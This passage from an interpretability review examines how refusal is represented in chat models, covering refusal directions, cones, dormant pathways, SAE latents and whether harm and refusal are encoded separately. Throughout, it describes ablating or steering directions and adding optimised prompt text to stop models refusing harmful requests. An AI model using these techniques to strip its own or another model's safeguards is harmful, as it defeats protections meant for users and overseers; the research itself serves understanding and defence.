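They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

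cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v)

where ablation applies at every layer, so that the comparison includes whatever earlier layers did with the edited activation. To find such directions, the researchers added a fourth loss, the squared change in each cosine similarity. They applied it to the first 90 per cent of the layers, because enforcing it near the output restricted the model's replies too much. The result is approximate independence up to that depth.

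In a series of searches, each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Several directions met this condition and still stopped refusals far more often than random vectors did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, perhaps because the growing number of constraints made the optimisation harder or because the model contains only a few such directions.

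In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers then ablated several independent directions at once. The success rate rose with each added direction, passed that of the difference in means at four directions, and improved little after that. Ablating several differences in means from different layers gave no comparable gain. Wollschläger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal, whereas the differences in means are versions of the same thing.

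### The directions that safety training adds

All of these directions come from searching for whatever changes the output. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, started instead from how safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests that had been reworded with known jailbreak methods to get a model to answer them. After training, the harmfulness score of its replies to these prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

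The researchers then took activations x from the model before this training and, at each layer, fitted the function Wx + b that best predicted the activations after training. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves its input unchanged. They decomposed W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for, and called the first one the dominant direction.

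The change took up few dimensions. Pan and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain a chosen share of its variance. After training on example refusals, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around the twentieth layer and returned to one in the last layer. After a second kind of training, which used pairs of better and worse replies, the number kept rising through the last layer, perhaps because those replies were more varied.

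In later layers, the dominant direction predicted refusal about as well as a linear probe trained to do so. The smaller directions responded more to how a request was disguised than to how harmful it was. In an example that the researchers wrote to interpret them, one direction at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks.

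Pan and colleagues also estimated how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25, using a method that traces a quantity backwards through the network and divides it among its sources. This contribution, called relevance, was 0.52 for the dominant direction at layer 14, 0.09 for the role-play direction, and −0.11 for the hypothetical-framing direction, which therefore worked against refusal.

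Two ablations are consistent with this. Removing one small direction at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Several features in earlier layers can therefore influence refusal by feeding into a single direction in later layers. A researcher who ablated the small directions one at a time would correctly find several that affect refusal, but these would not each be a complete refusal mechanism.

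The method can detect only what this round of training changed. It can miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic text, if training did not need to change them. The training data also contained many prompts built from the same few templates, which probably explains why the model acquired directions for them. Pan and colleagues expect more varied training data to produce more directions.

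### From many directions to many mechanisms

A model with only one refusal mechanism could produce most of the results on cones. Suppose again that later layers refuse when the projection onto a single vector b passes a threshold, and that a harmful request moves the activation a distance t along b. Ablating another direction v lowers the projection from t to

t(1 − (b·v)²)

Suppose a model refuses when an activation's projection onto b = (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 4, and a harmful prompt produces the activation 5b = (3, 4). Ablating (1, 0) lowers the projection from 5 to 3.2, and ablating (0, 1) lowers it to 1.8. Either ablation stops the refusal, and so does ablating any direction between them. Adding any of these directions to a harmless prompt's activation also raises its projection onto b. The whole quarter-plane therefore qualifies as a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal depends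 only on the projection onto b.

The same model predicts that the worst directions remove less of the projection as the cone grows. For N perpendicular vectors, the squared overlaps with b add up to at most 1, so at least one vector removes no more than 1/N of the projection (a fifth with five vectors). Adding a direction has no such limit, because a larger multiple makes up for a small overlap. This would explain why nearly every direction in the larger cones could still cause refusal.

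It would also explain the joint ablations in Gemma 2 2B. If four perpendicular directions have squared overlaps with b of 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, ablating them in turn removes 30, 50, 65 and 75 per cent of the projection. The success rate would rise by less with each added direction, and could exceed that of ablating the difference in means if the difference in means is only a rough estimate of b.

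Representationally independent directions could still feed a single refusal mechanism. Representational independence concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, not which later components read them. If a single unit triggers refusal when r₁·x + r₂·x is large, ablating r₁ need not change the strength of r₂ at any layer before that unit. The two directions can therefore be independent in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense and still be inputs to one mechanism. Their results do exclude a simpler account in which all the new directions work by weakening the difference in means, since the independent directions leave it almost unchanged.

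The number of directions that can each control refusal may differ from the number needed together to control it fully. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as one edits more dimensions, up to t, and hardly improves beyond that. This has to hold both for adding the directions and for ablating them, and a reply counts as a success only if it is coherent. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Three standard extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, so many directions can each control these refusals even though a second dimension adds almost nothing.

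However, five dimensions did not fully control refusals of harmless requests when models had been told to refuse everything, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal, though steering along any of them has much the same effect.

In some newer models, one direction does not even control refusals of harmful requests. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared several ways of finding directions in Qwen2.5-7B and four Qwen 3 reasoning models. Ablating the difference in means succeeded on 65 per cent of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, and on 80 and 51 per cent in the two smallest Qwen 3 models, but on only 7 and 6 per cent in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Ablating a five-dimensional basis found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method raised the figure for the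 8-billion model to 34 per cent. A faster method looks for the directions along which a nonlinear classifier's output changes most. Ablating three of these directions raised the 8-billion model's figure above half, but even ablating five left the 14-billion model's below a fifth. Ablating random directions had no effect in either model.

The extra directions failed the other half of the definition, which is that adding a direction should cause refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the top direction from the faster method made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, and adding any of the next three did almost nothing. Winninger suspects either a mistake in the implementation or a wrong picture of the refusal subspace. The extra directions might carry information that refusal depends on without being enough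 to trigger it, like the small directions that Pan and colleagues found.

These Qwen 3 results are the best evidence here that removing refusal can require more than one direction, but they do not show how many mechanisms there are. The models reason before they answer, whereas the directions came from activations at the end of the prompt, so the search could have missed a direction that matters only during the reasoning. Winninger also warns that scores depend heavily on which model grades the replies and what instructions it is given.

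### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An optimised direction may also work through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary refusals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this objection about a related edit called patching. Patching takes one input's activation, projects it onto a direction v, and inserts that projection into the activation for another input. If the output changes as expected, researchers usually conclude that the model stores the relevant feature along v.

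Their smallest counterexample is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. h₁ does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect it but is zero on every normal run. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the direction does not include h₃. The patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs, and patching along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ turns that difference into a nonzero h₂. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a dormant pathway.

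The same pattern appears in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where it should prefer "Mary". Patching a direction optimised within one MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average, although earlier work had found that layer unimportant for this task. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output shrank the cut to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire layer did not reduce the preference at all.

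Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the small network. Removing the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, moving the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would also count a faithful direction as an illusion. They also call the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's choice of name at most 4.2 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift in the model's preference matters even when its choice stays the same, since several components usually share a task.

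Both sides accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether an explanation of the model should include dormant pathways, which ordinary inputs never activate. For refusal, a direction that works through a dormant pathway is enough to show that the direction can control refusal, but it should not count as evidence that the model uses several mechanisms to refuse.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimise directions in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass an edit there as it can bypass an edit to an MLP. When Makelov and colleagues took an optimised residual-stream direction in GPT-2 and removed the part that the relevant later components could not read, the direction kept most of its effect.

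Ablation in the residual stream can still mislead in a similar way. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 10 on every prompt and later layers ignore it. The model refuses when the second entry exceeds 4, and on a harmful prompt that entry is 5. The direction (0.96, 0.28) lies mostly along the ignored entry. The activation's projection onto it is 9.6 + 1.4 = 11, so ablating the direction subtracts 11 × 0.28 = 3.08 from the second entry, which falls to 1.92, and the model stops refusing. If the first entry had been 0, the second would have fallen only to 4.6, and the model would still have refused. An optimiser could therefore select a poor direction that looks effective only because of such a constant. Requiring representational independence gives some protection against this, because the ablation changes the second entry, but the directions in a cone do not have to be independent.

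In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common editing methods, including patching along a difference in means, push a model into states it would not otherwise reach. They call this harmless when later layers ignore the change and "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways, and they stress that the distinction depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An experiment by Pan and colleagues gives an example involving refusal. When they suppressed most of the small directions, the model refused less, but its activations did not become more like those for harmless prompts, and along the dominant direction they moved away from them.

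Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger directly by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. They then optimised directions to change which pronoun a model chose. Where the planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful edits relied on those pathways. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in GPT-2 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

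One experiment by Liu and Chen closely resembles the search for independent refusal directions. They barred the optimiser from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, and it still changed the pronoun in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly through the planted pathways. A search that excludes the known refusal direction and still succeeds could be finding pathways of this kind.

In unmodified models, however, Liu and Chen found that successful edits rarely depended on unusual activity in later neurons. They reran these edits while holding later neurons within the range they occupy on natural inputs with the same answer, and checked whether the edits still worked. For ordinary edits, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on unusual activity. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded 2,232 times when it excluded only the leading directions, and none of those successes depended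 on unusual activity. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the few directions the search excluded.

Qwen2.5-7B, which Wollschläger and colleagues also studied, was the exception. In that model, about 30 per cent of the restricted search's successes on verb agreement seemed to depend on activity outside the normal range. The test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination of values was abnormal. Liu and Chen's results show that the objection is realistic, but not that it applies to any refusal direction, because they did not study refusal.

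Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone can move their directions. They searched for additions to harmful prompts that would both weaken the first independent direction and lead the model to comply. These additions substantially reduced the direction's strength, and the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. The direction therefore lies at least partly in a region that text can reach.

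This does not show that the model uses the direction in ordinary refusals. The search targeted both compliance and the direction, so the added text may have caused compliance through another mechanism while also weakening the direction. The added text is also unlike what users normally write. A more convincing test would take pairs of natural requests, one refused and one answered, and swap only their projections onto the independent direction. If the model's decisions also swapped, even with later neurons held within their normal range, it would be much harder to attribute the effect to a dormant pathway.

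## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

Most of the experiments so far treated refusal as a response to harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests they can't carry out, such as transcribing audio, and requests that leave out necessary information. If one mechanism produces all these refusals, the directions for different kinds should be similar, and ablating one direction should affect every kind. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, tests this with 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

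### Eleven sets of prompts

Six of the sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern missing capabilities, with requests for something a text model can't produce or requests that treat the model as a person with a body and a past. Two more contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set, which the researchers label over-refusal, comes from XSTest.

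For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Ten of the sets share the same pool of harmless prompts, so their directions differ mainly because of the prompts the model should decline.

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, while those for general harmful requests and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. The four directions for missing capabilities and missing information formed one cluster, and the other seven formed another. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.97 or more, so sampling error does not explain these differences.

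The XSTest direction contrasts the suite's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so it is not really a direction for false refusals. Joad and colleagues separately computed a false-refusal direction by comparing harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. Its average cosine with the usual direction, which compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, was only about 0.10. If both directions encoded only the decision to refuse, they would be roughly parallel.

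The 11 sets also differ in more than the reason for refusing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the sets' prompts come from independent sources and that no set isolates missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, addressed both problems with 213 groups of four matched prompts. For example, one prompt in a group might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. Each is paired with a similarly worded control that the model can answer. They subtracted the controls from the refused prompts in three chat models and in versions of those models with further refusal training.

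The directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. In Joad and colleagues' data, the directions for general harmful requests and unsupported requests had a cosine of 0.30. The two studies cover different kinds of refusal, but the gap suggests that unmatched prompts can make refusal directions look more different than they are. However, Joad and colleagues' controls suggest that topic is not the main cause of the difference.

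Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto an axis halfway between the two. This is not additional evidence, because it follows from the cosine c between them:

projection onto the halfway axis = √((1 + c)/2)

For c = 0.70, the result is 0.92. Training a linear probe on one kind of refusal and testing it on the other is a better test of what the two kinds share. Probes trained to tell safety refusals from their controls classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly. Probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

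Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. As evidence, they report that the component specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero until the last few layers, where the two kinds of refusal separate. However, they did not scale this component by the length of the activations, which usually grows with depth, so an early difference could be easy to miss. Their steering experiments show that both directions can increase refusal, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma, but do not test whether the model commits to refusing before it specifies the grounds.

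### What steering changes

Joad and colleagues steered the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. At the main reported steering strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Llama and Qwen also refused at least 85 per cent of both kinds with every direction except the one for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect. They conclude that all the directions act as one control knob that raises correct and false refusals together.

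But once a model refuses almost everything, the directions can hardly differ in their effect. Results for Gemma at lower strengths show larger differences:

| Steering strength | Directions | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Missing capability or information (4) | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 10 | Safety and XSTest (7) | 93–97% | 21–29% |
| 30 | Missing capability or information (4) | 91–96% | 38–40% |
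| 30 | Safety and XSTest (7) | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 60 | Missing capability or information (4) | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 60 | Safety and XSTest (7) | 99–100% | 96–100% |

An appendix to the paper accordingly describes the near-identical behaviour as "the high-strength limit of a family of curves".

These differences could still come from a single mechanism that responds to one vector. A direction that overlaps half as much with that vector would then need twice the strength for the same effect. The table roughly fits this, since the capability and information directions at strength 60 cause about as many false refusals as the safety directions at 30.

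Two directions have the same trade-off if they cause equally many false refusals whenever they cause equally many correct ones. Gemma is a poor test because it already refuses about nine in ten harmful prompts at the lowest strength. Llama is a better one because it starts at 44 per cent. At a strength of 1, the safety and XSTest directions raised that to between 56 and 60 per cent, and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26 per cent to between 30 and 33. The other four directions caused about as many false refusals but raised refusals of harmful prompts only to between 46 and 55 per cent. This is weak evidence that the safety directions are more selective, because the differences amount to a few prompts out of 100.

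The lower-strength results also don't fit the stated design well. Llama starts at 44 and 26 per cent instead of 50 and 50. If Gemma started at 50 per cent, a small push towards refusal would have had to reduce its false refusals to below 30 per cent. The test prompts may have differed between experiments, so comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between tables.

The stated reasons for refusing depended more clearly on the direction, at least in Gemma. A language model classified the reasons that the steered models gave for refusing 25 harmful prompts. Gemma cited its own limitations in every reply when steered along the two missing-capability directions, and treated the request as unclear in 76 per cent of replies when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma could reply that it couldn't act in the real world,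 that it didn't understand, or that stealing was wrong, depending on the direction. The effect was weaker in the other models. Steering Llama along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person still produced safety explanations more often than any other kind.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They used harmless questions with missing evidence, false premises or no mathematical solution to compute a shared direction for abstention, which means declining because a reliable answer is not possible. This direction's cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction was between 0.25 and 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They also asked Gemma 3 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The model called this a trick question when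 steered along the abstention direction, but refused it as sexually suggestive when steered along the safety direction.

Each direction still affects the behaviour associated with the other. Before Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Afterwards, they stopped refusing 72 to 100 per cent of them. First removing the abstention direction's overlap with the safety direction made the effect substantially smaller in Qwen and Gemma, but barely changed it in Llama, from 88 to 87 per cent. Either the remaining part influences refusal through later layers, or the measured safety direction misses part of what those layers use. The edits in Llama and Qwen were large, at 65 per cent of a typical activation's length, but edits of the same size along a random direction had little effect.

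### What ablation removes

Ablation, unlike steering, cannot make up for a small overlap with more strength, so it should expose differences that strong steering hides.

Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction computed from safety refusals, then tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused. Gemma still refused 0 to 15 per cent of the prompts in the safety and XSTest sets, and 34 to 45 per cent of those in the four capability and information sets. Ablating a safety direction therefore also removed more than half of the capability and information refusals.

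Another experiment seems to contradict this. The researchers pooled refused prompts from all 11 sets, ablated each category's direction in turn, and measured the share of refusals that disappeared. A low figure here means that ablation failed, whereas in the other experiment it means that ablation worked. They also tested a direction computed from prompts in all the sets, which is called a mixed direction in the main results.

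| Model | Refusals removed by single-category directions | Removed by the reported "mixed" direction | Average for evenly mixed directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% | 45.8% |

In Gemma, ablating the direction for general harmful requests removed only 1.8 per cent of refusals. The difference in measures does not explain this low figure, because about 70 per cent of Gemma's pool came from the safety and XSTest sets, and a direction that stopped nearly all of those refusals would have scored far higher. The two experiments must have used different safety directions. The choice of prompts seems to matter a great deal, since another direction from the same dataset, computed from a fixed set of 32 harmful prompts, removed 96 per cent of the pool's safety refusals. It is unclear why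 the direction for general harmful requests removed so few, especially as it was the closest of the 11 to Arditi and colleagues' direction.

The last two columns differ because the main results give the best of several recipes for each model. Qwen's 87.1 per cent came from the fixed set of harmful prompts, which is not a mixture of categories. Llama's and Gemma's figures came from the best of five random draws, using short questions that the models refused plainly. When the researchers mixed the categories evenly and averaged the results over five draws, the directions removed only 35 to 46 per cent of refusals.

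A single direction can therefore remove many kinds of refusal, but the evidence that mixing categories produces such a direction is weaker than the main results suggest. Even Gemma's best direction, which removed 97 per cent of safety refusals, removed only 41 per cent of refusals due to missing capabilities or information. In Gemma, the latter kind of refusal seems to depend on something these directions do not capture.

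### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues use the latents of a sparse autoencoder to explain why different directions have similar effects. At the last token before the reply, they measured how often each latent was active on refused harmful prompts and on answered harmless ones, then ranked the latents by the difference. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the 16,384 latents were among the top 1,000 for all 11 sets, and the researchers call these a shared core. Some other latents appeared in only one or a few of the top-1,000 lists and responded to narrower subjects, such as audio transcription or predictions for an exact date.

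On this account, each refusal direction is a different combination of core and tail latents. Steering along any of them strengthens the core, which makes the model refuse, while the tail affects how the refusal sounds. To test this, the researchers averaged the directions of just the top ten latents for each category and added the result to Gemma's activations. At the highest strength, the model refused 71 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 65 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. Randomly chosen latents had a much weaker effect.

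The core may be smaller than the overlap of 893 latents suggests. This kind of autoencoder has only about 90 active latents per token at that layer, so a list of 1,000 could include many that are almost never active on either set of prompts. Latents that are never active have a difference of zero, and if the ranking always breaks ties in the same order, the same inactive latents would fill the bottom of every list. Counting only latents with a clear difference would give better evidence.

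The core latents are also hard to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4 label each one from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labeled one latent "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. The researchers conclude that such latents encode features that depend on context, so a latent in the core doesn't necessarily represent refusal itself.

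A latent can also be active during refusals without causing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a latent associated with words such as "Sorry" and "Oops" was active on 97 per cent of one small model's refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open a reply with those words. Another latent, which writes the first token of a refusal, did have a causal effect. The study links the remaining latents to the refusal direction only by correlation.

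### Harmful requests and questions about the model

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used latents to test whether Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests by different means than it refuses questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Using ten prompts per category, they fitted one direction that separated harmful from neutral prompts and another that separated questions about the model from neutral prompts. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25. They present both as components of the usual refusal direction, but the direction for questions about the model has little in common with it, with a cosine of only 0.24.

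The researchers then ablated the 250 latents most closely associated with each direction at layer 20. Ablating the harm latents reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of self-reference questions at 100 per cent. Ablating the self-reference latents reduced refusals of those questions to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent. Ablating random latents had no such effect. Taken at face value, these results suggest two largely separate mechanisms.

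However, the classifier behind these percentages searched for stock phrases and also counted evasive replies as refusals. A language model, used as a second judge, separated explicit refusals from deflections, which change the subject or the framing without refusing outright. After the self-reference latents were removed, explicit refusals of the 20 questions fell from 65 to 40 per cent, while deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. The remaining two replies (10 per cent) were neither. Most of the apparent loss of refusal was therefore a change in how the model declined.

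Ablating the harm latents had a larger effect. According to the second judge, explicit refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 70 per cent, and a quarter of the replies were neither refusals nor deflections. The experiment gives some evidence that ablation can weaken safety refusals without weakening refusals of self-reference questions, but little evidence of the reverse.

Khindkar and Povarova also changed the register directly, by adding the difference in mean activations between harmful and neutral prompts to the model's activations on ten self-reference questions. Phrases from a list of safety language, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, but now often said that an answer could harm others. Since the list included "I cannot provide",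 part of the increase reflects a switch to formulaic refusals. Adding the self-reference direction to activations on harmful requests had a much smaller effect on self-reference vocabulary.

The researchers favour two separate circuits over two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism, because the two sets of latents begin to matter at different depths. Removing the self-reference latents had some effect as early as layer 9, while removing the harm latents had almost none. But at layer 31, removing the harm latents also weakened refusals of self-reference questions, and many of the leading latents at that depth concern apologies and warnings. We would expect this if separate detectors fed a shared later stage that writes refusals. The experiment used 20 prompts per category and only three layers, so it can't settle the question.

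### Latents that become active after an ablation

Ablation can also mislead if the network compensates for the loss. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for sets of latents that, when ablated together, stopped the models from refusing 861 harmful requests. Ablating a set of 2,538 latents in Gemma worked on about 33 per cent of the requests, and ablating a set of 110 in Llama worked on about 70 per cent.

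Many of these latents, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, had been inactive on some of the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive latent should do nothing, since its contribution is already zero. Yet when the researchers left the inactive latents out of the ablation, the number of successes fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that ablating the active latents caused some of the inactive ones to become active and restore the refusal. Earlier work had named this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

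In Llama, 74 per cent of the backup latents became active after the other latents were ablated, and about 97 per cent of those were active on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so activity there can't depend on whether the request is harmful. These latents may partly reflect a disturbance that the ablation causes on every prompt, and they are not a second detector of harm.

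The backup latents can still influence refusal. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened them on the opening marker in Gemma, the model warned that meditation was "potentially harmful", and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same kind of edit produced only broken text with repetitions of "no". The latents also depend on the autoencoder used. The researchers cite a finding that autoencoders with different random starting values share only about 30 per cent of their latents.

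Such compensation makes it harder to count refusal mechanisms by ablation. If capability refusals survive the removal of a safety direction, they may have always used a separate mechanism, or the ablation may have activated a backup that the unedited model doesn't use. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to measure which latents become active after each ablation and test whether blocking them removes the remaining refusals.

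## Is refusing the same thing inside a model as recognising harm?

The usual difference in means can't show whether a direction represents harm or refusal, because a chat model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. Suppose an activation holds one number for harm and another for refusal. Harmful prompts average (1, 1), harmless prompts average (0, 0), and the difference, (1, 1), mixes the two equally. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers, at (1, 0), and harmless requests that it refuses, at (0, 1).

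In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected such prompts for chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They concluded that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal and mainly at a different token.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template markers. They chose these tokens after noticing that refusal depended heavily on the markers. Attention can bring information from the whole request to either token.

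At each position, they took the refused harmful requests as one cluster and the answered harmless requests as another, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

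An online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation for the second pattern, which clustering can't rule out. The last token of the prompt might also represent harm, but wrongly on these prompts. A harmful request misrepresented as harmless would then sit among the harmless requests, and the model would answer it. Among the markers and the three tokens before them, the last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model.

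Zhao and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction from the difference between the cluster centres at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction by comparing refused with accepted prompts at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions. This is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because a model might represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary prompts don't distinguish the two directions' effects.

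### The reply inversion test

With an ordinary request, recognising harm and refusing lead to the same words. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two lead to different words. They put the request inside a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore has to use an agreeable word to report harm and a word that resembles a refusal to report harmlessness.

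The researchers then steered the model while it answered. Their two examples are a user who wants to make a cake and a user who wants to make a bomb:

| Request | Answer before steering | Edit | Answer after steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
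| Bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer to the bomb question from "Certainly" to "No", the word that means "harmless". A higher estimate of harm can't explain that change. The simpler explanation is that the direction makes refusing words more likely, whatever the question. The cake question is weaker evidence. A higher estimate of harm should have changed the answer to "Certainly", and it stayed at "No", but a direction with no effect would also have left it there.

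The harmfulness direction, by contrast, leads to refusals on ordinary requests and to "Certainly" on the cake question, so it doesn't promote a particular word. Both replies make sense if the model now treats the request as harmful.

A reader of the online summary asked what counted as a refusal in this test, since "No" answers the question rather than declining it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it fails to produce a true refusal and perhaps doesn't mediate refusal. The researchers replied that the "refusal rate" they had plotted was the rate of "No" answers. They described "refusal direction" as a functional name for something fairly shallow, which makes words that mean refusal more likely. They left open whether models also have a general concept of declining to answer, or whether refusal in a model is just the production of such words. They said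 that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering could give mixed results, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes answering with something like "No".

The test gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a judgment, because the same vector has opposite effects on the wording in two settings. It gives less evidence about the refusal direction, which could represent a decision to decline or a set of opening words.

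The harmfulness half of the test has replicated better in Qwen2.5-14B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 per cent in a first run but none in a second, which included a random direction of the same length as a control. In that second run, it pushed the replies towards "safe". The claim that one direction changes the model's judgment is therefore less secure for Llama-3.1 than for the models Zhao and colleagues tested.

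Jailbreaks and further training can also stop a model from refusing requests that it still represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that, with some jailbreak prompts, the activations moved towards the cluster of accepted requests at the last token of the prompt but stayed near the harmful cluster at the last token of the request. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harmfulness. These results led to Latent Guard, a detector that uses the harmfulness signal, and to *HARC* (2026), a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

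### Harm differs more by category than refusal does

According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions may vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This would be expected if a model first represented fraud, violence and other harms in different ways and then converted them all into the same kind of reply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found different refusal directions, but the largest differences were between safety refusals and refusals due to missing capabilities or information, so the two findings don't conflict.

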